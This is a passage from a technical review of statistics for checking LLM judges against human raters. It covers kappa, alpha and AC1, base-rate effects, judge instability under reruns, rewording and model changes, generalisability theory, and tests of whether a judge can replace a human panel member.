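For GPT-5, there are 250 of one label and 10 of the other, with 8 disagreements, so alpha is 0.17. Both alphas are close to the kappas. The small differences arise because alpha pools all raters' labels to estimate chance agreement, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each rater's label rates separately.

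Alpha also needs a difference function, which plays the same role as the weights in weighted kappa. In Krippendorff's main example, four observers grade 12 items from 1 to 5 and leave 7 of the 48 grades blank. Alpha is 0.743 if the difference function treats the grades as unordered categories, 0.815 if it treats them as ranks, and 0.849 if it treats the distances between them as meaningful.

A single alpha for the panel and the judge together is a poor measure of the judge. With five people and one judge, 10 of the 15 pairs of ratings on every item don't include the judge, so alpha can be fairly high when the people agree with each other but the judge disagrees with them. It is better to calculate alpha for the people alone and then compare the judge with each of them.

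| Data | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|
| Two raters, unordered labels | Cohen's kappa |
| Two raters, ordered grades | Weighted kappa, with the weights stated |
| Three or more raters, or missing grades | Krippendorff's alpha, with the matching difference function |
| Numeric scores | ICC for absolute agreement, with the consistency form beside it |

### The dispute over base rates

In 1990 Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) illustrates them with made-up tables of 100 items. In the first paradox, each of two pairs of raters agrees on 85 items, but kappa is 0.70 for the pair whose labels split about evenly between yes and no, and 0.32 for the pair who say yes to most items. In the second, each pair agrees on 60 items, but kappa is 0.13 for raters who lean the same way, with 70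 and 60 yes labels, and 0.26 for raters who lean opposite ways, with 60 and 30. When raters differ over how common a label is, less agreement is expected by chance, so the same observed agreement gives a higher kappa.

The first paradox matters more for explanations because the share of defective explanations varies so much between studies. Take the earlier example of a judge with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false positive rate, and assume the human raters label everything correctly.

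| Base rate of defective explanations | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 90% |
| 10% | 90% | 0.59 | 0.87 | 50% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.43 | 0.88 | 32% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.14 | 0.89 | 8% |

The judge's accuracy on each kind of explanation is the same in every row, but its kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.14. Kappas from studies with different base rates therefore aren't comparable.

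The AC1 column shows the best-known alternative. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, objected to the way kappa models chance. In Gwet's own model, raters are sure of most items, label those correctly, and toss a coin for the rest. An agreement counts as chance only if at least one rater tossed a coin, and half of such items end in agreement. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet approximates it from $\pi$, the average of the two raters' yes rates, on the reasoning that guessers would produce an even split. The probability of a guess becomes $4\pi(1-\pi)$, and half of that is the chance term:

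$$\text{AC1} = \frac{p_o - 2\pi(1-\pi)}{1 - 2\pi(1-\pi)}.$$

Gwet motivates this with 125 cases on which two raters agree 94.4% of the time, yet Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is surprisingly low at −0.03. All 118 agreements are on the positive label, and each of the other seven cases received the negative label from only one rater. If the negative label meant "unfaithful", these ratings would provide no evidence that either rater could recognise an unfaithful explanation.

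In *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, Vach and Gerke (2023) raise a similar objection. The term $2\pi(1-\pi)$ is the probability that two independent raters with the same yes rate would disagree, so AC1 compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. For a given level of observed agreement, AC1 rises as labels become more lopsided, even though agreement is then easier to reach. In their example, two raters each say yes 90% of the time and agree on 80% of items, the minimum those rates allow. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. They also reject Gwet's proof that AC1 is less biased, because the proof measures bias against a true value defined within Gwet's own model.

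*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* fairly criticises kappa for not distinguishing raters who say yes to most cases out of habit from raters who do so because they correctly recognise that most cases are positive. Kappa also calculates chance agreement as if raters guessed on every item, which no one does. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) describes expected agreement as the product of a model of how raters behave, which the data don't reveal. Switching from kappa to AC1 changes that model, so AC1 measures something different and is not a corrected kappa.

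In the Goal Encoding data, AC1 is 0.96 for Claude, 0.934 for GPT-5, and 0.935 for a program that always prints YES. AC1 is therefore unsuitable as the main statistic for finding unfaithful explanations.

The base rate doesn't explain GPT-5's low kappa either. When half the descriptions are bad, $p_e$ is one half, and kappa equals the detection rate minus the false positive rate. GPT-5 caught 1 of 8 bad descriptions and wrongly flagged 1 of 122 good ones, so its kappa on a balanced set would be about 0.12, lower than the 0.18 it got, while Claude's would be 0.73.

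### Verbal bands and small samples

Papers often describe kappa values in words. On the scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged that the cut-offs were arbitrary. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* also gives a scale by Douglas Altman, which uses "good" instead of "substantial", and calls both scales only a guide. The labels don't account for the base rate, so agreement for the judge with a 90% detection rate would be "substantial" at a base rate of 50% and "slight" at 1%. They work even less well for AC1, because AC1 is usually higher than kappa on the same data.

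The bands also hide the uncertainty. Claude's 0.69 counts as substantial, but the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.43 to 0.94, which covers three bands. GPT-5's interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.51. The formula is unreliable with so few rejected descriptions, so it is safer to look at the detection rates directly. The exact 95% interval is 35% to 97% for 6 detections out of 8, and 0.3% to 53% for 1 out of 8. The other 122 descriptions don't narrow either interval, because they contain no information about how often a judge catches a bad one.

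Both judges labelled the same eight descriptions, so comparing them item by item is a stronger test. According to the published figures, either Claude caught five that GPT-5 missed and GPT-5 caught none that Claude missed, or the counts were six and one. If the judges were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur with probability 0.06 in the first case and 0.13 in the second. GPT-5 was probably the worse judge, but these eight items don't establish that by the usual 5% standard.

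The human labels are also uncertain. Each of the 12 people saw at most 15 descriptions, so most of the 130 descriptions had only one human rater. If the human labels were wrong for two of the eight, Claude might have caught all the truly bad ones.

Measuring a detection rate of around 75% to within ten points either way takes about 72 defective items. If 8 in 130 explanations are defective, a random sample would need nearly 1,200 explanations to contain that many. *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* advises researchers who can control the mix of defective and sound items to balance it. This uses raters' time well, but raw agreement and kappa then apply only to the artificial mix. The detection and false positive rates also apply to the real mix, provided the added defects are as hard to spot as natural ones.

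### Reporting each class separately

To address the paradoxes, Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed reporting agreement on positive and negative decisions separately. Agreement on a label is twice the number of items to which both raters gave it, divided by the total number of times they gave it. On YES, Claude's agreement with people is 238/243, or 98%, and GPT-5's is 242/250, or 97%. On rejections, Claude's is 12/17, or 71%, and GPT-5's is 2/10, or 20%. *Measuring agreement among several raters* recommends calculating a kappa for each category, which is useful with three or more labels, but with two labels both kappas are equal.

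When one set of labels serves as the standard, it is more natural to report the judge's accuracy on each true class. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that researchers choosing a judge should do this instead of using kappa, because correcting for chance is irrelevant when the truth is known. It proposes averaging the judge's accuracy on the two classes. This average is 86% for Claude and 56% for GPT-5, and a judge that always gave the same answer would score 50%. The argument is strong for defects that an experimenter planted, but human labels are a weaker standard. The average can also hide which class the judge gets wrong.

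Zaman and Srivastava illustrate the problem with their own judge. Their study of planted hints used a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, to decide whether an explanation acknowledged that the hint had influenced the answer. They labelled 100 explanations by hand to check it, and tried GPT-4o on the same set. Their percentages imply these counts:

| | gpt-oss-20b: yes | gpt-oss-20b: no | GPT-4o: yes | GPT-4o: no | Total |
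|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: acknowledges the hint | 5 | 11 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| People: does not | 9 | 75 | 1 | 83 | 84 |

The small model's accuracy is 80%, which is lower than the 84% it would have got by always answering no. Its *precision*, the share of its yes labels that people confirmed, is 5 out of 14, or 36%. Its *recall*, the share of people's yes labels that it found, is 5 out of 16, or 31%. GPT-4o has higher accuracy, at 87%, and much higher precision, at 80%, but that precision is based on only five yes labels. Its recall is 4 out of 16, or 25%, so both judges missed most of the explanations that acknowledged the hint.

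The choice of denominator also changes how bad an error looks. Zaman and Srivastava report the small model's nine false alarms both as 11% of the 84 explanations that don't acknowledge the hint and as 9% of all 100 explanations. They were more worried about the 11 missed acknowledgements, because their argument concerned explanations that leave the hint out. The overall pattern held when they repeated two of their analyses using only explanations with no hint-related words, which supports their conclusion but doesn't change the judge's accuracy.

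Studies increasingly report several statistics together. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha, pairwise kappa and raw agreement, because one label often dominates in safety data. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports agreement, kappa and AC1 for each label, but omits kappa for one subset, where it is undefined because every item has the same label by design. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) prefers AC1 to kappa and separately counts the relevant studies that the model wrongly excluded. That count is more useful to its readers than either coefficient, because wrongly excluding a relevant study is a worse mistake than including an irrelevant one.

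A report on a judge of explanations should include at least the full table of counts, or the detection and false positive rates with the number of items behind each. Zaman and Srivastava's two judges show why a single agreement score is not enough. Hand labels identified 16 of the 100 explanations as acknowledging the hint. The small model counted 14, because its 9 false alarms nearly cancelled its 11 misses, while GPT-4o counted 5. On this sample, the small model gave the better estimate of the overall rate despite being less accurate, and GPT-4o was better at picking out individual explanations that acknowledged the hint. Choosing a judge by accuracy or by kappa (0.33 for GPT-4o against 0.22) would have meant using GPT-4o for both jobs.

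## Whether the judge agrees with itself

Researchers usually measure a judge's agreement with people by having it grade the explanations once, with one prompt and one version of the model. A second run, a reworded prompt, a different order of options or a newer model could each produce different grades for the same text. Each of these changes needs a separate test, because a judge can be almost perfectly stable under one and erratic under another.

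### Repeated runs

Language models normally pick each word partly at random, so a judge can give different grades for the same prompt. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open judges three times each with identical prompts and settings, and computed Krippendorff's alpha as if the runs were separate raters. On SummaC, where the judge decides whether a summary is consistent with its source, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.79 for Qwen 3. On MT-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two chatbot conversations, alpha was 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56 respectively. Even Qwen 3 gave the same MT-Bench verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

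The obvious way to make a judge more consistent is to turn off its randomness. When Haldar and Hockenmaier did this, accuracy on SummaC fell by 0.2 to 0.7 points. That is about the ordinary spread between runs, so turning off randomness may not lower accuracy at all, though they concluded that it does. A majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

The remedy is also incomplete on cloud services. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) held four commercial judges to one version, set their randomness to zero and ran each ten times. The chance that two runs gave different verdicts on the same item ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%, depending on the judge and the benchmark. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it averaged 4.9% on Arena-Hard, a set of user requests, but the verdict changed only on a minority of items, which were close calls. On those items, two runs disagreed about 40%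 of the time.

This kind of instability largely averages out in overall results. Gemini's list of the top five models was the same in all ten runs. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), an unchanged rerun moved the overall score by about a point but changed the outcome for 21.2% of individual prompts. Researchers can therefore tolerate more variation between runs when estimating the share of faithful explanations in a large sample than when determining whether a particular explanation is faithful.

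### Wording and order

To separate the effect of wording from random variation between runs, *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave each item to a judge four times, twice with one instruction and twice with a reworded one. It then subtracted the judge's agreement on identical prompts from its agreement across the two wordings. When Llama 3 8B rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, it gave the same grade on 100% of identical prompts but on only 66.8% of reworded ones. Rerunning the same prompt would not have revealed this 33.2-point drop.

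Across the judges with usable results, the average loss was 18.1 points for coherence, 5.7 for factual accuracy, 4.5 for choosing the preferred response and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage. Of these tasks, rating coherence is the most similar to the 1-to-5 plausibility ratings common for explanations. Much of the instability in coherence ratings comes from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to disagree with itself. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the grades into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss for coherence fell to 7.4 points.

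Subtracting agreement on reworded prompts from agreement on identical ones can mislead when the judge is already erratic. One DeepSeek judge gave matching coherence grades on 63.0% of identical prompts and 62.8% of reworded ones. The difference is almost zero only because the judge was already so inconsistent that rewording could hardly lower its agreement. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore set aside results where agreement on identical prompts was below 90%. No independent person or model checked that their paired instructions called for the same judgment, though pairs such as "factually correct" and "accurate" seem equivalent.

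The effects of wording also don't carry over reliably from one judge to another, so a prompt that proved robust with one model needs to be tested again with the next. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), changing the prompt's format shifted one judge's scores by more than 5 points, while changing the randomness shifted them by at most 0.6. The format effect was a different size for a second judge, which was grading another model. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) attributes 1.2% of the variance in scores to the prompting strategy alone and 5.6% to the particular combination of strategy and judge.

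A judge that scores high on repeated runs can still change its verdicts when the order of the answers changes. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B had the highest alpha of the judges listed across identical runs on MT-Bench (0.992), but it changed 18.9% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower alpha (0.958) and changed only 3.8%.

The order of the rubric can affect grades even when a judge sees one explanation at a time. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that judges favour score options at particular positions in the list, much as they would in a multiple-choice question. When one prompt asks for several grades, the order of the criteria also affects those grades. Averaging over a few random orders of the options reduced the error for most models.

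### Changing the judge model

Providers retire models, and researchers often replace an old judge with a newer one, assuming it will do at least as well. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested this assumption in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* by comparing four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading answer pairs, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7% between the two smallest Qwen3 models. On PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons, accuracy was 77.9% for the smallest Qwen3 model and 76.9% for the largest.

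Only two of 18 comparisons between neighbouring models showed a significant change after correction for multiple tests, both between models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. No MiniMax release differed significantly from the one before it. Stronger judges were less sensitive to answer order, but the newest MiniMax model still changed 14.7% of its LLMBar verdicts when the answers were swapped, compared with 32.0% for the smallest Qwen3 model.

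Two judges can be equally accurate but make their mistakes on different items, so stable accuracy doesn't guarantee stable grades. When Ayyagari compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 as judges on Arena-Hard, they ranked about 5 of 45 pairs of models in opposite orders. A validation result therefore applies only to the version of the judge that was tested. A team that keeps its human-labelled explanations can test a new version on them before relying on it, checking individual verdicts as well as overall accuracy.

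### Generalisability theory

Researchers can use generalisability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, to work out how many runs or wordings they need, which they can't do from a list of separate stability figures. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains that the theory splits measurement error into components such as raters, test items and occasions, whereas older test theory had a single error term.

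Suppose one judge grades a set of explanations under several equivalent wordings, with repeated runs of each, and the variance of its grades splits like this:

- 0.50 comes from differences between explanations that hold across wordings;
- 0.20 comes from explanation-by-wording effects, where some explanations do better under one wording and others under another;
- 0.10 is run noise.

If the researcher averages over $n_w$ wordings with $n_r$ runs of each, the generalisability coefficient is

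$$G = \frac{0.50}{0.50 + \dfrac{0.20}{n_w} + \dfrac{0.10}{n_w n_r}}.$$

It estimates how consistently the averaged grades would order the explanations if the researcher drew new wordings and new runs.

| Wordings | Runs of each | Grades per explanation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50/0.80 = 0.63 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 0.50/0.708 = 0.71 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.50/0.60 = 0.83 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 0.50/0.575 = 0.87 |
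| 12 | 1 | 12 | 0.50/0.525 = 0.95 |

Running three wordings once each gives a higher coefficient than running one wording twelve times, with a quarter as many runs. Extra runs reduce only the 0.10 that comes from variation between runs, so the coefficient for a single wording can't exceed 0.71, even with unlimited runs.

A researcher who uses only one wording won't see this limit. An explanation that does unusually well under that wording does so in every run, so its advantage looks like a real difference between explanations. The apparent stable variance is 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70, and the reliability of a twelve-run average seems to be 0.70/0.708, or 0.99. The reliability that would hold for other wordings is 0.71.

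Yang and colleagues observed the same limit in majority votes over repeated runs. On LLMBar, the errors of repeated Qwen3 votes had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97. At 0.95, five votes carry about as much information as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.95) = 1.04 independent ones. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Some wordings may also produce higher grades for every explanation. $G$ does not count these differences, and neither does the consistency form of the ICC. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, therefore reports both $G$, a relative coefficient, and an absolute index of dependability that counts them, as the agreement form of the ICC does. If these differences added a variance of 0.10 to the example, the relative coefficient for a single grade would still be 0.63, but the absolute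 index would be 0.50/0.90, or 0.56.

Estimating the components requires a small pilot in which the judge scores every explanation under every wording at least twice, because one run per wording is not enough to separate the 0.20 from the 0.10. The wordings must also measure the same construct, since variance from switching between mention and dependence would not be error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives an example from a multiple-choice test. Differences among four prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, which led to many cut-off responses, and counting those as wrong would have raised the share to 70%.

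Messing also applied the theory to a safety benchmark. The judge model accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall score, the wording by itself for less than 0.5%, and the interaction between the two for another 12.4%. Moving from one judge and one wording to three of each cut the projected standard error by 49% but took nine times as many judge calls. Using five wordings, three judges and eight runs took 120 times as many calls and gained only another 5%. These figures are for an average over 141 items, which cancels most of the variation between runs, so they don't show that a single run is enough to grade one explanation.

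Adding more items doesn't remove the error that comes from relying on one judge and one wording. In Messing's simulation with data from the Chatbot Arena website, 95% confidence intervals based on a single judge and wording contained the average over three judges and five wordings only 78% of the time at 2,000 comparisons. The larger sample had narrowed the interval around the result from that one judge and wording.

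### Coefficients that describe the items

Some reliability statistics need neither repeated runs nor correct labels, which makes them appealing to anyone who already has a judge's grades. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested three of them on 210 short answers to science questions. The right verdicts were known because the answers were built from sentences that did or did not satisfy a ten-point checklist. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a yes or no for each point, and 180 of its outputs were complete enough to score. It was wrong on 4.72% of verdicts.

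The Kuder–Richardson coefficient, KR-20, measures whether answers that satisfy one checklist point tend to satisfy the others. With $K$ points, a share $p_j$ of answers passing point $j$, and a variance of $s^2$ in the total scores,

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right).$$

The statistic came to 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the correct verdicts. A perfect grader would therefore also score about 0.52, so the statistic doesn't measure the judge's reliability.

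The KR-20 formula has no term for the correct verdicts or for a second grader, and its result depends largely on the spread of the totals. In Zhu's material, about 55% of answers satisfied each point, so the sum in the formula is close to 2.475. The standard deviation of the correct totals was 2.16, which gives a KR-20 of 0.52. If the answers had been more alike, with a standard deviation of 1.6, KR-20 would have been 0.04. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.72%, Zhu moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by changing how much the answers differed. Judges with error rates of 10% and 20% could get almost the same value, 0.45 and 0.46, on different sets of answers.

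With one judge and one prompt, the analysis has no separate variance component for the judge's mistakes. A mistake repeated throughout one answer looks like a difference between answers, and a mistake repeated on one checklist point makes that point look easier or harder. The near-match between 0.5223 and 0.5231 is partly a coincidence, as Zhu acknowledges. Independent errors at the same rate would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but the judge's errors clustered in particular answers and questions, and this clustering raised it again.

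The other two statistics resemble the accuracy of a pass-or-fail decision. The dependability index Φ(λ) is a ratio of average squared distances from the pass mark. Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the ten checklist points as a sample from a larger pool and estimates how often an answer's result matches the one it would get on the whole pool. With a pass mark of five points, the results were:

| Statistic | Judge's verdicts | Correct verdicts |
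|---|---|---|
| KR-20 (no pass mark) | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Φ(λ) | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| Share of pass-or-fail decisions that were correct | 0.928 | 1.000 |

The right-hand column shows the check that Zhu recommends, which is to compute the same coefficient on correct labels. If error-free grading gets about the same value, the coefficient reflects the items and is no evidence about the judge. Anyone with correct labels for even part of the set can run this check and also report error rates directly. This judge accepted 10.4% of the points that an answer lacked and rejected 0.1% of those it contained. Counting the 30 unusable outputs as errors lowers the last row's value from 0.928 to 0.795.

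Without correct labels, one can vary the wording instead, but a few wordings give only a rough estimate. In Zhu's simulations of studies with three wordings, an index averaged 0.87 but ranged from 0.67 to 0.99 in the middle 90% of studies. Three wordings may be enough to improve a grade, as in the example above, but they are too few to estimate the 0.20 precisely.

Even when a test varies the wording, its reliability ratio depends on the items being judged. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* tests judges with typos, extra line breaks and paraphrases, and treats a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model is unfit to judge. Zhu objects that this reliability rises with the variety of the samples. In the worked example, cutting the variance between explanations from 0.50 to 0.10 lowers the single-grade coefficient from 0.63 to 0.25, although the judge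 is no noisier than before. Studies should therefore report the variance components as well as the coefficient. Zhu's experiment used one judge and only 13 scored questions, but the objection follows from the formulas rather than the results.

### Items that are hard for people and for judges

A panel of judges can match people's average grades and still be erratic on different items. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, looked for this in grades of 1,600 news summaries by eight people and 17 open-weight models. Each grader scored coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance from 1 to 5. The analysis used a many-facet Rasch model, which separates the quality of a summary from the severity of whoever graded it:

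$$\log\frac{P(\text{grade } c+1)}{P(\text{grade } c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of summary $i$, $\rho_r$ the severity of grader $r$, $\delta_d$ the difficulty of scoring well on criterion $d$, and $\tau_c$ the difficulty of the step from grade $c$ to the next. If the right-hand side is 0, the two grades are equally likely. In that case, with a grader one unit more lenient, the higher grade would be $e^1$, or about 2.7, times as likely as the lower.

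Cong and colleagues fitted the model separately to the people's grades and the judges' grades. For each summary and criterion, they then averaged the distance between the actual grades and the grades the model predicted, and called this average "residual hardness". A summary of middling quality has low hardness if everyone gives it about a 3, and high hardness if its grades scatter between 1 and 5 for reasons that the graders' severity can't explain.

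The two groups' quality estimates correlated at 0.37, but their hardness scores correlated at only 0.15. Part of that gap is probably noise, because each human quality estimate draws on 32 grades and each hardness score draws on only eight. Averaging hardness over the four criteria raised its correlation to 0.28.

Noise is a poor explanation for the differences between criteria, however, since each criterion was graded on all 1,600 summaries. With each group's median as the cutoff for a hard grade, 74.7% of consistency grades were hard for the judges and 50.8% for the people. For coherence, the figures were 34.8% for the judges and 57.3% for the people. The judges had more trouble checking a summary against its source, and people varied more when grading how well its parts fit together. The two groups' average quality scores can still match because they pool all four criteria and let scattered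 grades cancel out.

The study used summaries, one prompt and models of at most 14 billion parameters, so its figures may not hold for explanations or stronger judges. Cong and colleagues suggest sending people the items that are easy for people but hard for judges. Their classifier had only modest success predicting those items from the text. Given one such item and one other, it ranked the right one higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

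## Deciding whether a judge can replace a member of the human panel

A judge can give stable grades and still be a poor substitute for a person. A fairer standard than perfect agreement with the human panel is whether the judge does about as well as one more person would, because the panel's members don't agree perfectly with each other. Two recent statistical tests apply this standard. Neither checks whether the panel was well chosen, so a bad judge can pass if it wasn't.

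### Choosing the raters

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend at least three raters. With only two, there is no consensus to compare the judge with, and one person's quirks can decide the result. More raters make the reference steadier. If one rater's grades have a reliability of $r$, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of $k$ raters:

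$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

With $r = 0.60$, the average of three raters' grades has a reliability of 0.82, and the average of five has a reliability of 0.88. Going from three raters to five takes two thirds more grades, which could instead cover two thirds more explanations with three raters each.

Calderon and colleagues also recommend expert raters where possible, or at least well-trained crowd workers. This suits criteria with a right answer, such as whether an explanation identifies the fault that crashed a program. For plausibility, experts can be the wrong choice, since they may reject an explanation that most users would find convincing. If only one expert is available, researchers can treat the expert's grades as the standard and check whether the judge matches them more closely than less qualified raters do. A team could make a judge look good by recruiting weak raters, so Calderon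 and colleagues ask researchers to describe the raters and report how well they agreed with each other.

Raters should record their grades before discussing them. Both tests depend on how much people differ when they work alone, and discussion removes some of those differences. Labels that raters settled by discussion, such as those in *FaithCoT-Bench*, can serve as a reference but can't show how far one more rater would have differed. Hiding the source of each explanation also helps. Khan and colleagues concealed which model wrote each one and shuffled the models' outputs.

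The size of the unit people grade also matters. A five-step argument fails if one necessary step is false, but a rater who gives the whole text a single label may overlook the error. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) found signs of this in human labels of summaries, where "faithful" means supported by the source document. Under the usual rule, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful, so a three-sentence summary with one should get 0, even though its sentence labels average 0.67.

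The four benchmarks had no sentence labels, so Zhang and colleagues had five language models judge each sentence. They compared the human label for each summary with the lowest and the average of its sentence verdicts. On two benchmarks, the human labels correlated more strongly with the average than with the lowest verdict for all five judges. On the larger of these, the biggest judge's correlations were 0.47 with the average and 0.39 with the lowest verdict. On the other two benchmarks, the average had the stronger correlation for only three of the five judges.

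Careless judges could produce the same pattern, because one false alarm changes the lowest verdict completely but the average only slightly. Zhang and colleagues checked 492 sentences by hand and calculated that the judges' error rates were too low to explain the result. They also reviewed some summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five judges had rejected the same sentence. Of those 78 sentences, 61 were unsupported.

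A judge that correctly rejects an explanation for one bad step will disagree with a lenient panel, and a more lenient judge will look like the better replacement. To prevent this, raters can grade each step of the explanation, and researchers can then combine the grades by a stated rule.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon and colleagues' test sets aside one rater at a time and compares the judge with that person. For labels such as "sound" and "unsound", it works as follows:

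1. Set aside rater $j$. For each item, find the share of the remaining raters who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as rater $j$.
2. Let $\rho^f_j$ be the share of items on which the judge matched the others at least as well as rater $j$ did. Let $\rho^h_j$ be the share on which rater $j$ matched them at least as well as the judge did. Ties count towards both.
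3. Test whether $\rho^f_j > \rho^h_j - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the judge's lower cost.
4. Do the same for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The *winning rate* is the share of raters against whom the judge passes. A rate of at least 0.5 justifies replacement.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers such as students, and 0.1 for crowd workers.

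Suppose three people label 100 explanations. With the first person set aside, the judge and that person match the other two equally well on 70 items. The judge does better on 12 and the person does better on 18. Then $\rho^f = 0.82$ and $\rho^h = 0.88$, a difference of 0.06 in the person's favour. The test statistic is the difference minus the allowance, divided by the standard error:

$$t = \frac{0.06 - \varepsilon}{0.0547}.$$

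The $t$ statistic is −2.56 with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ (p-value about 0.006) and −0.73 with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ (p-value about 0.23). If the counts were the same for the other two people, the judge's winning rate would be 1 with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and 0 with $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

The same grades would therefore justify replacing these people if they were experts, but not if they were crowd workers. The allowance is larger for experts because they cost more and are usually more reliable. But mistakes may be more serious in work that needs experts, which is a reason for a smaller allowance. Calderon and colleagues accept any value that a researcher can reasonably justify. In their experiments, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. Researchers should therefore choose the value before they see the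 grades.

The basic test is also unreliable when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose all three people approve 94 of the 100 explanations and reject the other six. A program that approves everything ties with each person on 94 items and loses on six, so the difference is again 0.06. With so many ties, the standard error is only 0.024. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$ the statistic is −5.9, so the program beats all three people even though it approves all six explanations they rejected.

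Something similar happened with the SummEval summaries, where people gave the top grade for consistency 89% of the time. Only a small Mistral model gave that grade about as often. It passed on consistency with an average $\rho^f$ of 0.87, compared with around 0.45 for the other models, although its scores on the whole dataset correlated with people's at only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight, which a study of mostly sound explanations should use.

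Among models of the GPT-4o generation, at least one combination of model and prompt passed the test on nine of ten datasets. Success often depended on the criterion. With images of skin lesions, for example, the models passed on colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A judge of explanations may likewise be able to replace a person on some criteria but not others.

### The AltRA-Test

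The Alternative Annotator Test follows individual raters, so each of them needs to grade at least 30 items, and preferably 50 to 100. Many panels don't work that way. In the Goal Encoding study, for instance, each person saw at most 15 descriptions. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, therefore swap individual grades instead of whole raters. Their test needs at least three human grades per item, but it doesn't matter who gave them. The procedure is:

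1. Draw items at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original set.
2. For each item, draw $k$ of its human grades, usually three. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for this all-human panel and call it $R_h$.
3. Replace one random grade on each item with the judge's grade. Calculate alpha again and call it $R_m$.
4. Take the change in agreement, $R_m - R_h$, and add a margin for the loss that the researcher will accept.
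5. Repeat this several hundred times. The judge passes if the 5th percentile of the results is above zero.

The margin is

$$\varepsilon = c\,\frac{k_c}{k}\,(1 - R_h),$$

where $c$ is the largest proportional increase in disagreement that the researcher will accept and $k_c$ is the panel size for which $c$ was chosen. Omar and colleagues recommend $c = 0.1$ with panels of three.

If the human panel's alpha is 0.60, with $c = 0.1$ and $k = k_c = 3$, the margin is 0.1 × 1 × 0.40 = 0.04, so the mixed panel's true alpha must be above 0.56. Its average alpha across draws must be higher still, to allow for sampling error. If alpha varies between draws with a standard deviation of 0.02, its 5th percentile is about 0.033 below its average, so the average must be above roughly 0.593. A judge whose mixed panel averages 0.58 would fail on this sample but might pass on a larger one.

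The judge's own agreement with people can be lower than the mixed panel's alpha. When two people and the judge grade each item, one of the three pairs of grades is still between people. If the judge and the people use each label about equally often, a mixed alpha of 0.56 is roughly the average of one human pair at 0.60 and two judge–human pairs at 0.54. In a panel of six, the judge has half as much effect on alpha, so the factor $k_c/k$ halves the margin to 0.02.

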